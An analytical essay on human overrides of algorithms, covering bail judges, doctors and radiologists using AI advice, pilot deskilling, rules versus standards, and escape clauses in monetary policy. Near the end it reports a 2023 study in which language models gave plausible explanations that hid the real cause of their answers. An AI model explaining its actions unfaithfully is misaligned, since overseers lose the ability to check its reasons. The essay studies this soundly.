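Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overruled it, and that 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The second figure has a wide margin of error, so the comparison with the tool is firmer. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted offences by their cost to society, so they can't be explained by judges focusing on the most serious crimes.

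The other 10 per cent of judges beat the tool. This does not seem to be luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

In the judges' defence, they usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. Judges who work like that will find few of the unusual facts that would justify overruling the algorithm, so the study cannot show how judges would do with more time and a chance to ask questions.

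### What the better judges used

The better judges overruled the tool about as often as the others, and for people with similar scores. They had no more years of experience, and a law degree made no significant difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Both groups used the tool's inputs in much the same way, so the researchers looked at how they used the rest of the report.

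The weaker judges tended to hold a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address against a defendant, though neither predicted much. They paid less attention to warnings that did predict trouble, such as a note that the person might be a threat to a victim. When asked what they considered in setting cash bail, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and how much money the defendant had, and the weaker ones put more on demographic facts such as race.

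The weaker judges were also more easily influenced by unrelated cases. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, such as murder or rape, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not measurably change.

Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, and there are two reasons for caution. They could seldom be sure whether an individual judge beat the tool, so their "high-skill" group includes every judge with at least a modest chance of doing so. The better judges also ordered drug treatment or supervision more often. If those measures kept defendants out of trouble, some of the judges' success came from changing defendants' behaviour rather than predicting it.

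### Going along with the machine

A person who is free to overrule an algorithm may also agree with it without thinking, or because agreeing is safer. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the judge's risk of blame, since the judge can presumably point to it if the defendant reoffends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, also found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and went back to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct before trial.

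American immigration officers had a clearer reason to object to an algorithm's advice. In June 2017 the risk tool that advised them on whom to detain stopped recommending release. Officers and their supervisors saw the change, but officers became only slightly more likely to overrule the tool's advice to detain, and supervisors became more likely to reverse the releases that officers did approve.

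Radiologists are a harder test, because they have years of training in the task the machine is doing. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, experience helped, but even the most experienced were right only 45 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the least experienced.

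Trials in which doctors consulted language models have given mixed results. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose and let half the doctors consult GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others 74, which is no real difference. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so many doctors evidently did not take its advice when it was right. In a second trial, 92 doctors answered questions about treatment, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors would accept wrong advice. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, and showed half of them advice with planted errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on diagnosis, against 85 for doctors whose advice was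 sound.

Doctors in these trials rejected some good advice and accepted some bad advice. The trials used written cases, so doctors had no patient to examine and no private information to add. Later models are also much stronger than GPT-4, which would probably make ignoring good advice more harmful and the remaining errors harder to spot.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, a person and a system together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the system, and worse than the system alone when the system was better. People who know more about a task than the system does also seem to be good at judging when to rely on it.

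### Pilots and endoscopists

A person who correctly spots an exception must still be able to do the job by hand, which the crew of flight 447 could not. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much of the automation they could use. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments mostly well, even if they said they seldom practised. Their thinking skills had declined more. Without the moving map, many had trouble tracking their position, working out the next step in the route, or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered most while the automation was flying did worst at these tasks.

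This fits Bainbridge's prediction that operators lose knowledge better than her prediction that they lose manual skill. But only sixteen pilots took part, and a larger study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann in 2016 did find a loss of manual skill. They had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand, without the usual guidance on the display, and those with less recent practice flew less precisely. The two results are compatible if pilots who lack practice can still handle an ordinary landing but lose fine control.

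The best-known evidence from medicine comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that took part in a trial of AI for colonoscopy. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor moves the camera through the bowel. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software arrived, the endoscopists used it for some patients and not for others. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, from the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). Given the margin of error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

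If the software caused the fall, it cut experienced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth within months. The study was observational, however, and although the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors, the patients in the second period may still have differed from those in the first. The endoscopists were also busier, with 795 examinations in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, including 734 with AI, and doctors find fewer polyps when they are hurried.

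In the 734 examinations with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was also lower than before the software arrived. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. So either the software was making up for only part of a loss of skill, or something else had changed that affected examinations both with and without AI. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some doctors to work without AI throughout, then comparing the two groups of doctors when all of them work without it.

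### Skills that nobody acquires

Beginners who start with the machine may never build the skill that experienced staff risk losing. In a school experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, nearly 1,000 Turkish pupils practised mathematics with or without help from GPT-4. Pupils with an ordinary chat version did 48 per cent better in practice than pupils without GPT-4, but 17 per cent worse in an exam that everyone sat without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers helped even more in practice and did no measurable harm in the exam.

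Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among working programmers in January 2026. They asked 52 people, mostly junior engineers, to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. They then scored 50 per cent on a quiz taken without help, while the others scored 67 per cent. Those who had asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had let it write the code. The researchers work with Anthropic, which sells such assistants, so the result went against the company's commercial interest. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what people would know after a year of work.

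### When overriding helps

Overriding works best when the person has relevant information that the formula leaves out. Staff who screen calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a computed risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that the staff, who had not been told of the fault, followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones. The staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see when a score made no sense without being better than the formula at weighing evidence. The hiring managers also had extra information, from interviews, but experts in Grove's studies used that kind of information badly.

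People also need to find out whether they were right. American weather forecasters find out every day. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) cites National Weather Service records in which forecasters' adjustments improved the computer's rain predictions by about 25 per cent and its temperature predictions by about 10 per cent. Computer forecasting has advanced a great deal since then, so the gain may now be smaller. A bail judge, by contrast, may never hear what became of a defendant, and can never learn what a detained person would have done if released. The evidence for feedback comes from comparisons like this one, not from a direct trial, but it is hard to see how people could learn which of their hunches to trust without feedback.

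The evidence that people should rarely overrule an algorithm is mixed. The advice holds for the hiring managers, and the arithmetic supports it wherever the formula is good. But the best bail judges overruled the tool as often as the worst, and a limit on overrides would have restrained both groups equally. The better judges differed in their reasons for overruling, so a court might do more good by telling its judges which facts predict trouble than by counting how often they disagree with the tool.

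Rarity also makes the other two conditions harder to meet. Someone who overrules a machine twice a year can learn from only two cases a year, and in between may stop looking for reasons to overrule it. One remedy is to have people record their own decision before they see the machine's, and to check both later wherever the outcome becomes known. The organisation then learns whose disagreements to act on, and the staff keep practising the judgement they would need if the machine were wrong.

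## How far the comparison with driving carries

Drivers who take over from cruise control usually find out within seconds whether they were right to, but bail judges and hiring managers who override a rule may never find out. Driving differs in several other ways from the decisions people compare it with, some favouring the machine and others the person.

### What the comparisons are meant to prove

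The comparison with cruise control on an open road is usually meant to show that machines should do the routine work and people should handle the exceptions. Milton Friedman used a car to argue nearly the opposite. In *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960), he compared the central bank to a passenger in the back seat who occasionally leans over and jerks the steering wheel. He thought the economy needed protection from the passenger more than it needed a skilled driver, so he wanted the money supply to grow at a fixed rate. The economist David Glasner writes in *Pedantry and Mastery in Following Rules*, on his blog Uneasy Money, that Friedman thought a computer could apply this rule and recommended abolishing the Fed. Friedman later gave up the rule.

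Scott Sumner, another economist, used driving to argue against both formulas and central bankers. In a post for Econlib (2017) he asked readers to choose between three buses from Zurich to Milan, over the Alps. Bus A, designed by "Johan Taylor", steers itself with a rear-mounted camera, turning left when it has drifted too far right and right when it has drifted too far left. Bus B is driven by "Johanna Yellen", one of the best drivers in Switzerland. (Janet Yellen chaired the Fed at the time.) Bus C sends live pictures from forward-facing cameras to 10,000 drivers in simulators and follows the average of their steering. Drivers earn a reward if their own steering would have been smoother and safer than the average.

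Bus C stands for a policy Sumner favours, in which the central bank takes its guidance from a market where traders bet on the economy's total spending. The drivers in the simulators represent those traders. The comparison is unfair to Bus A, because a formula does not have to rely on past data. In May 2020 the Fed's staff applied the Taylor rule to a forecast, though the forecast turned out to be poor.

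Sumner's readers found other weaknesses. Bob Murphy wrote that nobody would ride Bus C through the Alps until it had run for several years on flat roads, and that the same caution should apply to Sumner's policy. Sumner answered that he had written papers on how to test the policy and introduce it gradually. Another reader pointed out that the crowd can only steer towards a path that somebody has already chosen. Others objected that, unlike a mountain road, the economy's road has edges nobody can see and shifts in response to the steering, and that its passengers disagree about the destination.

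In a later post for Econlib, from 2023, Sumner used a car to make a narrower point. A Ferrari with its accelerator halfway down overtakes an old minivan whose accelerator is 80 per cent down. He compares the pedal to the interest rate and the speedometer to the growth of total spending. A low interest rate therefore does not prove that the central bank is encouraging spending, just as a pressed pedal does not prove that a car is going fast. The comparison works well here because it illustrates one relationship and does not depend on who is driving. Sumner himself noted that it is limited, because a car responds to its pedal almost at once, while the economy takes a year or more.

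### Driving, interest rates, market halts and bail

| | Driving | Interest rates | Market halts | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Mostly: arrive without hitting anything | Stable prices and high employment, which can conflict | Orderly prices, with no agreed measure | Court attendance and no new crime, weighed against liberty |
| Quick feedback | Seconds | A year or more | Minutes, but nobody sees the same market without the halt | Months, and never for people who stay in jail |
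| Many similar past cases | Millions in ordinary traffic, few at odd scenes | A handful of recessions | Four American market-wide halts in 2020 | Tens of thousands in one city |
| Safe stop | Often the kerb, seldom on a freeway | None | The halt is the stop | None |
| Time to decide | Seconds | Weeks, or days in a crisis | Seconds | Minutes, though a court could allow more |
| Do others change their behaviour in response? | A little | A great deal | A great deal | Somewhat |
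| Who answers for a mistake | The driver or the maker, often in court | The committee, to Congress and the public | Exchanges and their regulator | The judge, to voters or a higher court |

Danielsson's criteria for using AI in financial regulation cover several of the same points. No column matches driving on every row. Bail is closest to ordinary driving in the number of past cases, which is why a simple points system can do well there, but a judge cannot safely stop and wait as a driver can. Detaining a defendant while waiting for more information harms the defendant, and releasing him may harm someone else. Market halts are closest to emergency driving, because decisions must be made in seconds and stopping is possible.

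The comparison makes rules look safer than they are for interest rates, because a self-driving car can often stop when its software cannot handle the conditions, and a central bank has no equivalent option. Leaving the rate alone is still a decision. If the rate is zero and inflation rises from 2 to 5 per cent, the cost of borrowing after inflation falls from −2 to −5 per cent, so borrowing becomes cheaper even though the bank has not changed its rate.

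The comparison with driving also makes human judgement look worse than it is. Much of the evidence against relying on drivers as a fallback concerns the few seconds they have to take over. The Fed's committee had 12 days between its two emergency cuts in March 2020, and could read, argue and telephone other people. Drivers' long takeover times are therefore not evidence of whether such a committee decides well. More time does not guarantee a timely decision, however, since the committee had months in 2021 and still acted late.

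Of the differences in the table, the comparison with driving most obscures how other people change their behaviour in response to a rule. Workers respond to the inflation they expect, and traders respond to the trading halt they expect. This happens a little on the road too, where pedestrians who know that driverless taxis always stop for them may step out more freely. But a driver can usually learn the road and then rely on it, while a central bank faces Goodhart's law, under which a statistical pattern tends to break down once policy relies on it.

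Drivers also share the consequences of their mistakes. One of Sumner's readers preferred the bus with a driver on board for that reason, and felt the same about pilots. Central bankers, bail judges and remote assistants mostly have no such stake, so they need some other reason to be careful. Glasner points out that judges must justify their decisions, and litigants can appeal, because judges have power over people's lives and property. He thinks a central bank lacks such power and need not accept the same constraints. That seems to understate a central bank's power, since a rate rise can cost thousands of people their jobs and they cannot appeal.

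### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between rules and judgement as a choice about when to decide what the law requires. A law against driving above 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers settle its content before anyone drives, while a law against driving at an excessive speed is a *standard*, because a court settles its content afterwards. Lawmakers have to work out a good speed limit only once. Under a standard, every court has to work out what speed was excessive, and so does every driver who wants to know beforehand.

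The number of uses is therefore crucial. Let n be the number of cases, s the cost of deciding one of them afresh, and W the cost of writing the rule. If applying a finished rule costs almost nothing, it is worth writing when

n × s > W

Invented figures can illustrate the cruise-control argument. Suppose that writing and testing a rule for a driverless car costs $200,000, and that staff cost $2 each time a car asks for help. The rule pays for itself after 100,000 cases. If the fleet will meet a million empty bags, asking staff every time would cost $2 million, so the company should write the rule. If it will meet 20 residents holding up tablecloths to warn of a fallen power line, asking staff would cost $40, so the company should leave those cases to staff.

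The sum leaves out the cost of mistakes, which dominates for some rare events. Suppose that airliners come dangerously close 20 times a year, that crews relying on their own judgement would collide in one case in 100, and that crews with a collision-avoidance system would collide in one in 5,000. The system would then prevent about 0.2 collisions a year. If a collision costs a billion dollars, the rule is worth nearly $200 million a year, even though any one pilot may never use it. The rarity of a case therefore justifies leaving it to people only if they can handle it tolerably well.

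Someone must also have thought of an event before anyone can write a specific rule for it. The company could estimate the cost of a tablecloth rule only after hearing about the tablecloth. Before that, it could only choose between a general instruction, such as to stop, and leaving the decision to a person.

AI can reduce the work of writing rules, since software can draft them and test them in simulation. It can also reduce the work of deciding each case afresh, if a model rather than a member of staff answers the car's question. The choice between fixed rules and case-by-case decisions then depends on which kind of work shrinks faster.

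| | Cost of writing the rule | Cost of each fresh decision | Cases needed to justify the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200,000 | $2 | 100,000 |
| Both fall a hundredfold | $2,000 | $0.02 | 100,000 |
| Writing falls faster | $2,000 | $0.20 | 10,000 |
| Deciding falls faster | $20,000 | $0.02 | 1,000,000 |

If both costs fall in proportion, the dividing line does not move. Legal scholars have predicted movement in each direction. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect machines to translate a lawmaker's broad goal into a vast catalogue of simple commands, which they call micro-directives. A driver might see a speed limit calculated for that road at that minute, given the rain. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts more standards instead. It argues that people avoid standards because they cannot tell how a court will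 apply them, and that better legal search and prediction will reduce this uncertainty.

Neither forecast much strengthens the case for human judgement. In the table, fresh decisions become cheap because a machine makes them. A minute of a person's time still costs about the same, so as the alternatives get cheaper, a company will have to justify each human decision by its quality.

### An override that costs something

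In Kaplow's calculation, either the rule or a person decides each case. An escape clause combines the two, so that the rule holds until something bad enough happens. Susanne Lohmann's 1992 paper *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* sets out the standard model. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, which helps people believe that inflation will stay low. The government can still overrule her, but it loses something by doing so. After a small shock, it would lose more than it gained, so she does as she thinks best. After an extreme shock, it would gain more than it lost. She knows this and gives way just far enough to avoid being overruled, so the clause affects policy even if nobody ever invokes it.

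The Bank of England Act 1998 has a clause of this general kind. It lets the Treasury give the Bank directions on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", by an order that lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it.

Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, shows how the cost sets the threshold. His model is about governments that promise to hold their currency at a fixed rate and lose political capital if they change it, but the same arithmetic works for the earlier example of a bank that promises zero inflation. Unemployment there is normally 5 per cent and the bank would like 3, so it starts with a gap of two points. Let a shock add u points. If people expect no inflation and the bank keeps its promise, its loss is (2 + u)². If it breaks the promise, its best choice is to let inflation close half the gap, which halves the loss. The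 gain from breaking the promise is therefore (2 + u)²/2, and a bank that pays a cost c for doing so will break it after a bad shock when

u > √(2c) − 2

If the penalty for breaking its promise is 8, the bank keeps the promise until a shock adds two points to unemployment. A penalty of 18 raises the threshold to four points, and a penalty of 32 raises it to six. If the penalty is below 2, the bank breaks its promise even in an ordinary year, so making the promise achieves nothing.

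Obstfeld mainly warns that the same cost of breaking the promise can lead to a good outcome or a bad one, because people's expectations change the gain from breaking it. Suppose that eight years in ten have no shock, one has a shock of five points, and one has an improvement of five points. Breaking the promise has a cost of 7, which falls on the officials personally and so does not count in society's loss.

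| Arrangement | Inflation people expect | Average loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can ever break the promise | 0% | 9.0 |
| Escape clause, and people expect its use only after bad shocks | 0.4% | 7.9 |
| No promise at all | 2% | 10.5 |
| The same escape clause, and people expect its use in ordinary years too | 2.1% | 10.9 |

In the second row, breaking the promise in an ordinary year would gain the bank only 2.8, less than the cost, so it keeps the promise and people are right to trust it. In the last row, people expect 2.1 per cent inflation and have set their wages accordingly, so keeping the promise would push unemployment above 7 per cent. Breaking it gains the bank 8.4, more than the cost, so the bank breaks it, as people expected, and the clause that gave the best result now gives the worst.

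A cost of 18 would prevent the bad outcome in this example, because 8.4 would no longer justify a break but a five-point shock still would. In practice, nobody knows the right cost that precisely. In September 1992 Britain and Italy left the European exchange-rate system that Obstfeld had been writing about, after speculators bet heavily that they would stop defending their currencies.

Obstfeld also explains why the cost should fall only on the person who decides. A conscientious official already weighs harm to the whole country, so adding to that harm only wastes resources. He suggests a salary cut that goes back into the government's budget. He also allows the cost of raising the currency's value to differ from the cost of lowering it, which matters outside economics too. A bail judge who departs from a tool's advice risks public blame for releasing someone but seldom for detaining him,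 so she needs a stronger reason to release against the advice than to detain against it, although the law may call for equal thresholds.

### Four ways of sharing authority

Kaplow's sum and the escape clause help in choosing how to divide a decision between a machine and a person. Fisher and colleagues also distinguish how independently a system acts from how much it does. A robot vacuum that only crosses a room and avoids the furniture can work entirely alone, but it may need help if it must also plan around the household's day. Designers can therefore narrow a system's job instead of adding a supervisor, which is roughly what the designers of automatic emergency braking did.

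Where some supervision is still necessary, a person can confirm each action before it is taken. Waymo's cars requested this confirmation at some San Francisco junctions where the blackout had put out the traffic lights. By Kaplow's calculation, this arrangement suits rare cases, because the company pays for a human decision only when one is needed. But the calculation adds up cases over years and leaves out their timing, which was the problem in the blackout.

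Another arrangement is to let the machine act while a person watches and intervenes, as Tesla's Autopilot does. The driver can override it by pressing the brake, so a model with an easily used escape clause would predict frequent interventions for small reasons. In the crashes that NHTSA studied, most drivers braked in the last second or not at all. In Lohmann's and Obstfeld's models the person always sees the shock. On the road, seeing it is the hard part, because the driver has to pay attention for hours in which nothing happens. Autopilot also resisted small steering corrections, which made intervening harder.

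A machine can also stop and wait. The Chicago futures exchange paused trading during the Flash Crash, and prices then began to recover. One stopping rule covers many causes, so it is soon worth the effort of writing. It suits situations where waiting does little harm and something useful happens in the meantime, such as buyers coming back. When a driverless taxi stops in front of an ambulance, it does harm by blocking the way, and nothing useful happens while it waits.

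Finally, people can be free to override the rule as long as they record a reason. A reader of Sumner's post proposed something similar, a human driver who has access to the crowd's steering and must explain any departure from it. The Fed comes close to this when it includes a section on the rules in its report to Congress, but it dropped that section in February 2022, just when the explanation would have been most awkward. An escape clause needs someone other than the person overriding the rule to enforce the requirement to explain.

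Unlike a simple limit on the number of overrides, requiring a recorded reason should discourage weak overrides more than strong ones, because a good reason is easier to write down than a hunch. A judge could write "the victim has moved away" in a few seconds, for example. But people can learn to write the same empty sentence each time, and if only overrides need explaining, agreeing with the machine becomes the easy way to avoid trouble. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of the cases where the person agreed would reduce that incentive.

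### Whether a machine that reasons is still a rule

The comparison so far assumes that machines follow rules and that people weigh the facts no rule listed. One could object that newer AI systems also reason about situations that are new to them. Given a picture of a woman in the road holding up a tablecloth, a language model may well conclude that she is warning of something and that the car should slow down.

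By the definition used so far, such a system is still a rule, because training fixed the procedure before the situation arose. That reason is weak by itself, since a driver's habits also formed beforehand. Kaplow offers a better one by separating how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. A procedure can be very complicated and still be a rule, provided that people can know what it requires before they act. Casey and Niblett's micro-directives pass this test for the driver, who gets the command in time to obey it. A taxi that computes at each junction whether to go fails the test for other drivers, because they have to guess what it will do.

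The objection does weaken the claim that only a person can notice when a rule does not fit. Glasner borrows the mathematician George Polya's distinction between a pedant, who applies a rule to the letter whether or not it fits, and a master, who notices where it fits and keeps its purpose in view. Nothing in that account requires the master to be human, so whether a given system has mastery has to be tested.

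A system that can reason its way to a sensible exception can also reason its way to a harmful one. Kydland and Prescott argue that a rule is useful because policymakers cannot reconsider it. A central bank that handed its interest-rate decisions to a reasoning machine would still face the temptation to break its promise of low inflation, and workers would expect inflation as they would from a human committee. If the system is no longer a fixed rule, it loses this advantage and needs an escape clause that carries a penalty. It is hard to say what would count as a penalty for a machine, so the people who own or operate it would have to bear it.

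Copies of such a system are also identical, unlike human judges. The bail judges made different mistakes, so a court could learn by comparing their decisions. If one model advised every court, it would make the same mistake about every similar defendant, and there would be no better judge whose decisions could reveal it.

Recorded reasons are also harder to use for language models. Fisher and colleagues note that a regulator may need to know why a car broke the speed limit. A car that was using the wrong limit needs a different remedy from one that sped up to avoid a crash. A language model can supply a reason, but the reason may not be what produced the action. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples shown to two language models so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and gave plausible explanations that did not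 mention the pattern. Later models may give more accurate explanations, but an investigator would have to check this.

A company could test the objection by leaving some strange scenes out of a system's training, then giving the system and ordinary drivers the same time to respond to them. Police traffic breaks would be a good start, since many drivers meet their first one without instruction. The test would show how the system handles scenes that are new to it, but it would show less about events that nobody has imagined, because somebody has to think of a scene to put it in the test.
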